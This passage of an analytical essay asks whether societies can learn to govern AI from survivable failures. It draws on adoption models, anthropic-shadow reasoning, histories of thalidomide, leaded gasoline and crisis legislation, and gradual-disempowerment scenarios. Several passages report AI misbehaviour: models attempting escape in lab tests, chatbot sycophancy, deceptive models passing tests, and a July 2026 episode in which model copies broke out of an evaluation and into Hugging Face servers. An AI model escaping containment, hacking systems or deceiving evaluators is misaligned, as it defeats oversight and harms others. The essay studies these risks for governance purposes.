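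If the technology improves faster, the best policy takes even longer, almost 60 years in the example. This is because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and a short delay sacrifices relatively little when the eventual gains are very large. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that unregulated companies will adopt too fast, because they do not pay for all the harm.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) objects that waiting may teach people nothing. He calls the learning that Acemoglu and Lensman assume "lab learning", because it happens whether or not anyone uses the technology. In his own model, people discover harm only by using AI, and wider use makes discovery more likely. If they can also undo adoption, they should adopt faster than they otherwise would, to find out sooner.

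The value of adopting AI can depend heavily on whether people can reverse the decision. Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, that it has a 35 percent chance of also causing a harm of 3 in each, and that people value the second period at 90 percent of the first. If people learn nothing along the way, full adoption has an expected loss of 0.05 in the first period. If they can stop as soon as they discover harm, it has an expected gain of about 0.54 over the two periods, because they continue only if AI turns out to be harmless. If they cannot stop, full adoption has an expected loss of about 0.10, and the best choice is to adopt AI at a little under half of full scale, for an expected gain of about 0.09.

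Gans therefore recommends speed only in some cases. When adoption is irreversible, learning by doing makes an optimist more cautious and can make a mild pessimist bolder. He thinks learning in the lab works well for products such as drugs, but less well when the harm depends on how millions of people respond to a technology. He is mainly concerned about job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which he says resemble the harms of earlier information technology.

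Each side concedes some points to the other. Acemoglu and Lensman write that early adoption might teach people about misuse, which could justify experiments in a few sectors. They also say faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse. The dispute is therefore partly about facts: which dangers appear in laboratories, which appear only in use, and which decisions people can reverse.

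*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. In its model, nobody can undo an expansion of the technology, and some side effects appear only after enough time has passed, however widely people use it. The company knows more than the regulator and cares less about harm to others. The policy with the best guaranteed result is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology can expand in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. The NIH relaxed its rules on gene splicing in a similar way. The result doesn't establish what speed is safe, because the right cap depends on how likely harm is and how bad it would be.

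All three models assume that someone can still make decisions after the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman's disaster does permanent damage, but society survives it and decides what to do next. Gans's model always has a second period, which makes early experiments worthwhile. An unrecoverable failure would eliminate that period, so Gans's case for speed holds for harms such as misinformation but not for an unrecoverable danger that people could discover only by suffering it.

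### What survival shows

The fact that people have survived every disaster so far is weak evidence that unrecoverable ones are rare, because a disaster that killed everyone would have left nobody to record it. Accounts of disasters come from survivors. Pliny the Younger, for example, could describe the eruption that destroyed Pompeii because he watched it from across the bay.

Suppose each of 1,000 isolated islands has a 50 percent chance of a volcanic eruption in a given century, and an eruption has a 90 percent chance of killing everyone on the island. About 500 islands have no eruption, 450 lose all their people, and 50 have an eruption that people survive. Of the 550 islands that still have historians, only 50 have an eruption in their records. The historians would count one eruption for every 11 islands, when the true figure was one for every two.

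The survivors' figure is too low by a factor of 5.5, which Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) also derive from the same probabilities in *Anthropic Shadow*. They argue that the historical record systematically understates the risk of events that could have prevented anyone from being here, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. They say people should have no confidence in historical estimates of the risk of an event that would certainly kill everyone. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) had already argued in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that the Earth's long survival gives a false sense of security. They instead used the ages of planets to conclude that disasters able to destroy the Earth from outside happen at most about once in a billion years.

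Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the argument. The factor of 5.5 is correct for someone who already knows the true rate and wants to predict what survivors will find. But survivors have to infer the rate from what they found, and their survival is also evidence that the rate is low.

Suppose that 1,000 islands are violent, with a 50 percent chance of an eruption each century, and another 1,000 are quiet, with a 10 percent chance. If eruptions are as deadly as before, about 389 of the quiet islands will still have people after ten centuries, but only two or three of the violent ones will. An islander who does not know which kind of island she lives on should therefore think it is about 154 times as likely to be quiet as violent.

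She then reads the island's records and finds one eruption in ten centuries. Among islands with survivors, that record is about four times as common on violent islands as on quiet ones, which is the effect Ćirković and his coauthors noticed. Finding it lowers the odds in favor of a quiet island from 154 to 1 to about 40 to 1. She would calculate the same odds if eruptions never killed anyone. In Thomas's analysis the two effects always cancel, so with a long enough record people can trust the frequency they observe.

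Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who reads the Earth's history and was never in danger from its eruptions. She could have found that everyone on Earth had died, whereas Jack, who lives there, could not. But they have the same record, so they should draw the same conclusion from it. Thomas acknowledges that one step is controversial, because on some theories of evidence the number of observers matters. His argument is still stronger, because Ćirković and colleagues correct for what survivors fail to see but leave out the evidence that their survival provides.

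If Thomas is right, two centuries of industrial accidents that societies survived are real evidence that such accidents rarely destroy societies. But this record covers boilers, reactors and banks, and his method needs a long record of the same danger at a steady rate. Ćirković and colleagues also note that deep history generally provides little evidence about risks people create themselves. For advanced AI, the record is only a few years long. If u were 0.05, the chance of three years without a catastrophe would be 86 percent, so three safe years are almost no evidence that u is lower. If u rises with capability, they are even weaker evidence, because the systems people survived were less capable than future ones.

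## Failures that are hard to notice, trace or explain

A recoverable failure is useful as a warning only if people notice it, trace it, explain it and mostly agree that it happened. Any of these steps can fail even when everyone is alive and every institution is working.

### Thalidomide and leaded gasoline

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide, a sedative, in October 1957. Many pregnant women took it, and about 10,000 babies worldwide were born with severe defects, often with hands or feet growing almost directly from the trunk. Most doctors had never seen such a case. The Hamburg pediatrician Widukind Lenz asked mothers what they had taken during pregnancy, and some mentioned the drug only when he asked again, because they had thought it too harmless to mention. He warned the company in November 1961, and it withdrew the drug within two weeks, just over four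 years after sales began.

Leaded gasoline went on sale in Ohio in February 1923. In October 1924 five workers who had been making the additive in New Jersey died of lead poisoning, and the manufacturer suspended sales the next year. A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General examined drivers and garage workers, found no good reason for a ban, and called for more research. Sales resumed in 1926, and for decades the industry paid for most of that research. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried far more lead than was natural. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and his colleagues found that children with more lead in their baby teeth scored lower on intelligence tests. Algeria, the last country to sell the fuel for cars, stopped in July 2021, 98 years after the first sale.

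A product's harm is harder to notice when the illness it causes is already common. Suppose a product causes ten extra cases of an illness each year in a city of 100,000 people. If the illness normally strikes one person there every ten years, doctors will probably notice ten cases in a year. If it normally strikes 1,000 people a year, the total rises to 1,010, but chance often moves that total by about 30 in either direction (the square root of 1,000).

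The harm from lead was even harder to notice, because a child who loses a few points on an intelligence test does not look ill. Nearly everyone was also breathing lead, so researchers had few unexposed people for comparison. Researchers studying AI could have the same problem if most people use similar chatbots every day.

### Harms that never become news

Much of what researchers know about AI failures comes from public incident databases, which volunteers or software compile mainly from news reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six filters that a harm has to pass to get into one. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognize it as an AI failure, and a record of it has to survive. Then the record has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the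 database's definition. If each filter let through half of the cases that reached it, one in 64 would get in.

Some harms are noticed and reported much more easily than others. If an American chatbot says something shocking, the reply may go viral and the company may have to issue a statement. But a credit-scoring model could penalize people in certain postcodes for years in a country where few people speak English, and its owner might replace it before anyone had described the pattern. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, point out that journalists favor surprising or controversial cases, and that reports in the AI Incident Database come almost exclusively from English-language media. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that large English-speaking AI companies are overrepresented in the record.

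Incident databases can miss nearly all of the harm they are meant to record. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024, chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when American users sought support on the subject. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for that year, both of them suicides. The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's figures for its own users to every company's chatbots. Most of the conversations probably led to no physical injury, which is also why hardly any of them became news.

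The trend in the database was misleading too. Matching entries rose sixfold in 2025, from 2 to 12. The researchers estimate that bad conversations rose only from 2.4 million to 4 million, while all conversations on the subject rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from about 60 percent to 33 percent. Chatbots were probably getting safer per conversation even as the total harm grew, though Mengesha and colleagues put only a 59 percent probability on that pattern.

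*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, predicts that individual incidents will attract less press coverage as AI becomes routine. A regulator who saw fewer reported incidents each year would then not know whether AI had become safer or reporters had lost interest. Incident-reporting schemes could fill some of these gaps, but only for harms that somebody recognizes as AI failures.

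### Finding the source

People may notice a harm and still not know what caused it. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transportation with social media. After a crash, investigators can usually tell fairly easily whether the vehicle was at fault, and the company's reputation suffers at once. It is extremely hard to establish whether social media caused a harm to society, the research remains contested, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transportation and others social media.

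That is a significant concession, because one of Narayanan and Kapoor's main examples of learning from early failures is the self-driving car. A chatbot that millions of people consult about their health, marriages and politics is more like social media than a self-driving car. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is to gather evidence early and require transparency in each new area where people use AI.

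Even transportation failures were not always so easy to judge. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American car industry blamed crashes on reckless drivers until Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* drew attention to the industry's part in them. People still tend to blame whoever was closest. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman crossing the road with a bicycle. The software had failed to recognize her, but prosecutors charged the safety driver. The paper uses researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system they barely control. If the blame stops with the operator, the designers have less reason to change the system.

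An AI emergency might also look like an ordinary outage at first. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. AI did not cause it, and the company found the bad file within hours. But if an AI system were disabling the same networks, the first signs could be identical, and engineers might lose time looking for a bug. Reversing an update can fix a bug, but it would not stop an intruder, human or artificial, that still had working passwords.

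### How much explanation a repair needs

Investigators who trace a harm to an AI system may still be unable to say why the system caused it. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point on If Anyone Builds It through a comparison with Apollo 1. NASA's engineers could explain how the fire probably started and why the hatch was so hard to open, because they knew that the crew had to release the cabin's pressure first and that the vent controls were behind the fire. Yudkowsky and Soares instead compare AI developers to alchemists who watched their colleagues go mad and didn't know that mercury was the poison.

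Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. It was still a problem in August 2025, months after widely reported cases of psychosis and suicide. They write that nobody can analyze in detail what is going wrong, because developers grow AI systems through training rather than designing them part by part.

Some AI failures can be noticed quickly and partly explained. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT much more flattering, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company attributed the change partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. That explanation suggests a remedy, but it doesn't identify what changed inside the network, and sycophancy persisted after the fix.

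An explanation can cover what a system did, what in its training led it to do that, or what happened inside the network. Investigators can often establish what an AI agent did from records of its actions and written reasoning, and they have begun to use these records, as the evaluator METR did after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. AI developers have one advantage over NASA, which could not repeat the Apollo 1 fire in the same cabin. A model's weights survive its failures, so developers can put copies of the model in the same situation a thousand times and change one detail at a time. Outsiders can do this only if the company gives them access.

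By late 2026, interpretability researchers could translate some of a model's internal activity into readable text, but nobody could fully explain how a large model reaches its decisions.

Many failures can be fixed without an explanation of how they happen. Biologists did not identify the protein through which thalidomide does its damage until 2010, 49 years after doctors had learned enough to stop prescribing it. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. According to Kroll and colleagues, overconfidence in the design led people to ignore or discount the incidents. Eventually a hospital physicist in Texas and the machine's operator reproduced the fault, which appeared when the operator corrected an entry on the screen very quickly.

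Kroll and colleagues also describe a model that selected American patients for extra medical care. It underestimated how ill Black patients were because its developers measured illness by the cost of past care, and Black patients spend less on care for the same conditions. Researchers could find this fault by comparing the model's choices with patients' health, without knowing how it made each calculation. Kroll and colleagues conclude that AI systems are less novel and easier to assess than many people assume.

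This works well for failures that come from a bad measure, a hurried launch or an overloaded operator. It works less well if developers replace a faulty model with one trained in much the same way, since the cause of the failure may remain. Deception is the hardest case, because a deceptive model can pass the same tests as an honest one. Only knowledge of what happens inside the network could show whether a repair had worked. Yudkowsky and Soares are right to worry about that case. Kroll and colleagues do not answer this concern, because they reject the whole question of existential risk from hypothetical future AI.

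### Agreement, and the wrong lesson

Both the pessimists and the optimists doubt that experts will agree on what AI's failures mean. Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers have an incentive to play down alarming evidence, even in their own minds. AI systems have tried to escape in laboratory tests, but only occasionally and in contrived situations, so a skeptic can always suggest that the system was playing a role. Narayanan and Kapoor think consensus is unlikely because the two camps see the world so differently that evidence probably won't settle the dispute.

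Repeated incidents may make agreement harder. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that when a system tries a little harder to escape, it will not be news, and that a more competent attempt later will seem like an old story. They call this the Lemoine effect, after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who announced in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient. Almost nobody believed him, and anyone who raises the subject later has to overcome the memory of that false alarm.

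Legislators can act without full agreement, as Congress did after the 2008 financial crisis, but they need some shared idea of the problem, and even a clear disaster could give them the wrong one. Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect any such disaster to come from a fairly weak AI system, imagine a terrorist using one to make a biological weapon that kills a large part of the population. AI companies might respond that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the system into helping, the companies might say it was too stupid to notice and that the solution is a smarter system.

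The response to the 1924 deaths in New Jersey had a similar flaw. The victims were workers who had handled the concentrated additive, and the remedies were sensible precautions for handling it. They did little for the children who would breathe small amounts for years. The lesson of Yudkowsky and Soares's imaginary attack would likewise be more incomplete than false. Terrorists with AI would be a real danger, and tighter control over who can use powerful systems might reduce other risks as well. The harm would come from treating a faster race to build AI as the remedy.

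### Harms with no single event

With some harms, investigators have no accident to examine. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, criminals use household devices to attack infrastructure, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another. If anyone were able to hold an inquiry, it would probably start with the cyberattack. But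 a healthier society might have withstood the same attack, so the investigators would also have to explain how the previous 15 years had weakened this one.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control to AI without a single catastrophic event. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over more of this work, governments and companies have less reason to care what people want, and voting and consumer choice lose much of their influence. Each replacement may make sense to whoever decides on it, and a company that refuses to replace people may lose business to competitors that do. Changes in the economy, culture and government can also reinforce one another, for example when companies use their profits from AI to influence the law. Everyone might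 still be alive at the end of this process but have no practical way to change course.

If a failure is hard to notice or trace, the learning sequence might never start. The responders survive, but nobody can say when the harm happened or who was responsible for it. If people's influence over an institution fell by 3 percent a year, it would be 46 percent lower after 20 years, but no single year would look like an emergency. There would also be no focusing event, because focusing events are sudden by definition.

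Incident databases would not help much either. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) relied on two that define an incident as a single event, so gradual harms are easily missed. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that subtle persuasion and growing dependence on AI rarely produce anything a person could report on a particular day. It also found no child's own account in the records, which all came through journalists, litigants, regulators or the platforms themselves.

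Kulveit and colleagues conclude that gradual disempowerment could undermine the ordinary ways societies correct their mistakes. This directly challenges adaptive optimism, because a society could reach a position it cannot recover from through a series of steps, each of which it could have reversed.

### Whether slow harms leave enough time

One optimistic reply is that slow harm gives people time to react. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, describe feedback that makes the danger worse but none that would limit it, as if people would just watch. In 1811 and 1812 the Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines that threatened their jobs, and farm laborers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood's writers went on strike, partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička argues that a protest movement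 can spread quickly even when its causes grow slowly. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely. Uneven adoption would also let researchers see what happened in countries that used AI less, a comparison they lacked with lead.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, slow harms such as inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press matter more than sudden catastrophe. But they think these harms are unlikely to be existential.

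The history of leaded gasoline partly supports each side. People had plenty of time to act, and every country eventually stopped selling it for cars. But millions of children grew up breathing lead in the meantime, and the United States began to phase it out partly because it ruined catalytic converters, which new cars needed to meet other pollution limits. Scientists, courts and legislatures were also still able to act once they understood the danger of lead, whereas gradual disempowerment would weaken the people who were supposed to use the extra time. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He also notes that Kulveit and colleagues assume security forces equipped with AI could contain a revolt.

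Extra time is more useful if someone is measuring the change. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking figures such as labor's share of national income, though that is an imperfect guide because it also changes with trade, taxes and union strength. Kasirzadeh wants regulators in different sectors to share data and watch for dangerous thresholds, as financial regulators do, but admits that researchers don't yet know which early signs to look for. Patterson had better evidence for lead, because old layers of Greenland snow showed how little of it was in the air before people began smelting it. No similar record exists of how much control people had over their institutions before AI.

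## Why some disasters bring little reform, or the wrong reform

People can survive a disaster, understand it and still change very little. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Investigators explained the accident in detail, and the government broke up the agency that supervised drilling, but Congress passed no safety law comparable to the one that followed a much smaller spill in 1989. In March of that year the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil, less than a tenth of the amount later released in the Gulf. Within 17 months Congress had passed the Oil Pollution Act, which made spills more expensive for shipowners and phased in double-hulled tankers.

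### Groups with a proposal ready

Birkland's work on focusing events helps explain why some disasters lead to more reform than others. His 1997 book *After Disaster* examines how Congress dealt with earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, drawing partly on testimony at congressional hearings. Birkland argues that a disaster draws attention to a problem that only specialists had been discussing, and weakens whoever had kept it off the agenda. Groups that want change present the event as proof of a wider failure, while groups that benefit from existing policy try to limit its significance, for example by calling it a freak accident. The outcome depends heavily on which groups exist and whether any has a proposal ready.

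Hurricane protection had the weakest advocates. Hurricanes recur often and do enormous damage, but few organizations campaigned for better protection, so after each one Congress mostly discussed relief money. The political scientist Peter May called such cases "policies without publics". Seismologists and engineers, by contrast, had spent years on research plans and building standards for earthquakes, and their work helped bring about a national program in 1977 to reduce earthquake risk.

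Oil spills set environmental groups against oil and shipping companies. Before the Exxon Valdez ran aground, Congress had argued for about 14 years over who should pay for spills, and especially over whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. The accident ended the deadlock over existing bills, much as the elixir deaths did in 1937. After Three Mile Island, well-organized groups for and against nuclear power fought over whether the accident showed that reactors were dangerous or that their safety systems worked.

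Birkland studied one legislature and fairly few large events, and hearings measure attention better than they measure protection. Still, the amount of damage does not easily explain the contrast between hurricanes and earthquakes. The contrast suggests that a disaster without organized advocates will probably lead to compensation for its victims and little else.

Even when reform comes, it may be slight. In *Policy Shock*, Balleisen and colleagues found responses ranging from cosmetic measures to reorganized agencies, with stronger incentives for companies, greater transparency and tighter standards in between. Cosmetic and serious reforms can look alike for years, because both may produce a new law or a new agency. The book suggests that governments create permanent expert agencies to investigate crises and recommend policies. Such an agency could start work at once and would have less reason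 to favor an explanation that suited a particular group, but legislators could still ignore its advice.

### When a disaster crosses borders

Binding agreement between countries requires more than a severe disaster. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 and the Fukushima disaster of 2011 both have the highest rating on the international scale for nuclear accidents. Within five months of Chernobyl, governments had negotiated two binding conventions, one on warning other countries of an accident and one on providing help when an accident happens. After Fukushima, they adopted only a nonbinding action plan.

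The AI policy newsletter theoptionspace attributes the speed of treaty-making after Chernobyl to several conditions. Fallout had spread across Europe, and its source was clear. The International Atomic Energy Agency already existed, the Soviet Union was a member, and the agency's staff could draft a treaty. Soviet leaders were also becoming more open. The comparison with Fukushima is imperfect, because by 2011 the conventions were already in force and there was less to agree on.

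For the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, looked for similar conditions in three crises: the financial crisis of 2008, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and COVID-19. They concluded that four things determine whether a crisis leads to effective governance:

- whether people see the event as a shared danger or an isolated failure
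- whether someone with recognized authority can make decisions quickly
- whether institutions, legal powers and emergency procedures already exist
- whether the main players have enough reason to keep the reform going

The last of these depends partly on "policy entrepreneurs", people inside or outside government who promote a particular policy and build coalitions for it. They resemble Birkland's organized groups, but Wilkinson and colleagues emphasize what they do after a reform passes, when opponents try to reverse it.

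The WannaCry cyberattack met these conditions within Britain but not internationally. In May 2017 it locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and British hospitals had to cancel appointments and procedures. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organizations had not installed it. A security researcher stopped the attack the evening it began by buying a web address. Britain had recently set up a National Cyber Security Centre whose expertise other organizations respected, and after the attack the country centralized its response to cyberattacks. Wilkinson and colleagues found that the attack produced very little international governance, because no institution had jurisdiction or a plan.

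Three crises can suggest conditions for reform but are too few to test them. Wilkinson and colleagues credit the response to the 2008 financial crisis partly to a clear understanding of its causes, but that explanation is doubtful because members of the official American inquiry disagreed about the causes. Regulators may have needed to agree only that banks had too little capital, not on why.

### COVID-19 and risky pathogen research

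COVID-19 met few of the conditions. Governments have recorded more than 7 million deaths, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. But scientists still disagree about whether the virus came from animals or from a laboratory accident. The World Health Organization had little power over its members, and richer countries competed for vaccines. Governments agreed on a pandemic treaty in 2025 after more than three years of negotiation. According to theoptionspace, the treaty has no direct means of enforcement, the United States is not taking part, and governments have yet to settle how to share pathogens.

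Before the COVID-19 pandemic, some biosecurity experts already worried about gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a remote chance that such work had caused the pandemic should have been enough for governments to ban the riskiest experiments. If the chance was only 5 percent, the expected toll would be 960,000 deaths, based on the lowest estimate of the pandemic's excess deaths. The case for a ban also depends on how likely a future accident is and how useful the research is. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the benefits negligible, but many microbiologists disagree.

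In August 2025, they concluded that no such reaction had occurred and that the research continued "largely unfettered" around the world. This is now partly out of date for the United States. The White House had already issued tighter rules in May 2024, though they were narrower than its proposal of a year earlier, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* reports that on 5 May 2025, the day before those rules were due to take effect, the White House ordered officials to revise or replace them within 120 days. Officials missed the deadline (Reason, September 2025).

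The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, almost six and a half years after the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 an emergency. It bans federal funding for research that could do serious harm to society by producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or reviving an extinct one. An independent body will review borderline proposals. Scientists and institutions that fail to report banned work can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

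The policy also bans funding for creating mirror organisms, microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural life. Nobody has made one, so the ban is a precaution against a danger that has never caused a disaster.

The ban has large gaps. The U.S. Government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research would require a further act of Congress, because the policy mainly controls federal funding. The policy doesn't prohibit purely computational work, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless foreign "entities of concern" are involved. Officials will only monitor developments that combine AI and biology. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to write the detailed guidance.

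The policy may also be too broad. The American Society for Microbiology (2026) objects that the bans will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks the policy could prove too permissive or too restrictive, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Officials suspended 40 projects in 2025, and about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Those projects remain suspended.

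In August 2026 the NIH proposed replacing its nearly 50-year-old guidelines on gene splicing with a policy that covers all biohazards. The change would also reduce paperwork for low-risk research, according to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026).

COVID-19 led to slow, partial reform. The United States took more than six years to restrict its own funding, and two administrations wrote competing rules in that time. The dispute over the virus's origin probably contributed to the delay, although better laboratory safety would be useful whatever the origin was. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the issue has become so political that it may now be harder to deal with than before the pandemic.

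### The invasion of Iraq after September 2001

A disaster can also build political support for a policy that has little to do with its cause. On 11 September 2001, hijackers from al-Qaeda, a terrorist group based mainly in Afghanistan, killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. To prevent more hijackings, airlines installed stronger cockpit doors and Congress created a federal agency to screen passengers. But the United States also invaded Iraq in March 2003. The official commission on the attacks later found no evidence that Iraq had helped carry them out.

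The United States targeted Iraq after the September 11 attacks partly because a proposal was ready. A 1998 law had already made it American policy to support the removal of Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler. Yudkowsky and Soares write on the If Anyone Builds It website that members of the government who already wanted to topple him used the attacks as an excuse. Although the result was a war rather than a safety rule, the politics resemble Birkland's account of how oil spill legislation passed. In both cases, an organized group already had a plan when an opportunity suddenly arose. Having a proposal ready makes reform more likely, but it doesn't make the reform more likely to address the cause of the disaster.

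Yudkowsky and Soares draw some hope from this example. They think politicians might use a small disaster, caused by a fairly weak AI system, to ban superintelligence if people in government were prepared. If they are right about the danger, the ban would be a good rule even though the small disaster was a poor reason for it. But other groups will have plans ready too. A company might use the same disaster to argue for limits on its competitors, or a security agency to argue for more surveillance. A rule that doesn't fit the event is also easier to attack once the public learns what happened.

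### Laws written in haste and laws that fade

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* that Congress regularly makes this kind of mistake in finance. In her account, Congress passes major financial laws in a crisis, when it knows little about what has happened, so it adopts "off-the-rack solutions" that often fit the problem badly. The laws inevitably have flaws because financial markets change unpredictably, and those flaws are hard to correct because the American system of checks and balances makes any existing law difficult to repeal.

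One of Romano's main examples is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. In 2005 she argued that its rules for company boards and auditors were old ideas that reformers had promoted for years, and that research gave little reason to expect them to work. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) describes other scholars who share her suspicion. They call such statutes "bubble laws" and think temporary public outrage pushes legislators into acting too quickly.

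Romano's remedy is a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2013) explains that this would make it easier to review a crisis law once people were calmer and had more information.

Her 2025 draft, *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, compares crisis laws with other important financial laws. It reports that crisis laws have a larger regulatory impact, partly because banking gets more media attention before they pass and partly because the Congresses that pass them tend to have more liberal members. This is evidence that crises change what Congress does, but it doesn't establish that the resulting laws are worse, since a crisis may also be when stronger regulation is most needed.

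John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, replied to Romano and similar critics in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012). He agrees that major reform follows crises but thinks it could hardly pass at any other time. In normal years, banks have a lot to lose from regulation and organize to resist it, while millions of investors and taxpayers each have too little at stake to organize. A crash makes the public angry enough for legislators to overcome the banks' resistance. When attention fades, the industry regains its influence, and regulators delay rules, grant exemptions and enforce less. Coffee calls this rise and fall the "regulatory sine curve".

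The history of Sarbanes-Oxley fits his description. The law required outside auditors to check public companies' financial controls. Regulators repeatedly postponed that requirement for small companies, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them through the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened regulation elsewhere.

Romano says crisis laws are too hard to change, and Coffee says they erode. Both can be right, because a statute may stay on the books while exemptions and weak enforcement reduce its effect. The law could keep the flaws Romano worries about and lose the protection Coffee wants. But they disagree about what to do. If Coffee is right, a sunset clause would force a new vote just when the industry was strongest and the public least interested. A compulsory review that left the law in force unless Congress changed it would avoid that danger, though it would make bad laws harder to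 remove.

Public support for safety rules depends partly on how often disasters happen. A bank crisis every ten or twenty years does great damage, but it renews support for regulation. If a rule against a rare catastrophe works, nothing reminds people why they have it, so opponents can present the quiet years as evidence that it was never necessary.

### After an AI failure

To learn to govern AI from its failures, societies must survive those failures, understand them, and respond with rules that work. Suppose again that recoverable failures are ten times as common as unrecoverable ones. If every recoverable failure led to an effective rule, the chance that catastrophe would come first would be about 9 percent. If people diagnosed every recoverable failure correctly, but only half of these failures led to a rule and only half of the rules worked, the chance would rise to about 29 percent.

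Some of the political conditions for reform are missing for AI. Theoptionspace points out that no international body has both the technical knowledge and the diplomatic standing that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 1986. Wilkinson and colleagues add that private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems fail, that the United States sees no reason to constrain its industry through treaties, and that China cannot accept outside inspection of its models. They recommend giving national AI safety institutes a formal role in crises, so that governments can turn to an authority that the industry does not control.

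Several countries founded AI safety institutes after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made AI a political subject, so attention can lead to new institutions without a disaster. But the international summit Britain held at Bletchley Park in 2023 produced only nonbinding declarations.

Failures that reveal the greatest danger may bring less reform than failures that reveal a smaller one. Wilkinson and colleagues expect lasting results from crises that hurt all the major powers about equally, in fields where experts already have authority and countries already cooperate. An AI failure that froze bank payments around the world could meet those conditions, and financial regulators would probably respond with rules for AI in banking. An AI system that escaped its developers' control for a few days inside one company would meet hardly any of them. The visible harm might be small, rival governments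 could treat the escape as one company's or one country's problem, and no international body would have the authority to investigate.

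## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as a test

An escape of roughly that kind happened in July 2026. While OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, hundreds of copies broke out of their test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody was hurt. OpenAI rightly called the attack a "warning shot", and it is documented well enough to compare with each step of the learning sequence.

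### What the agents did

Most of the facts come from two accounts published on 26 August: OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI for the evaluator METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research.

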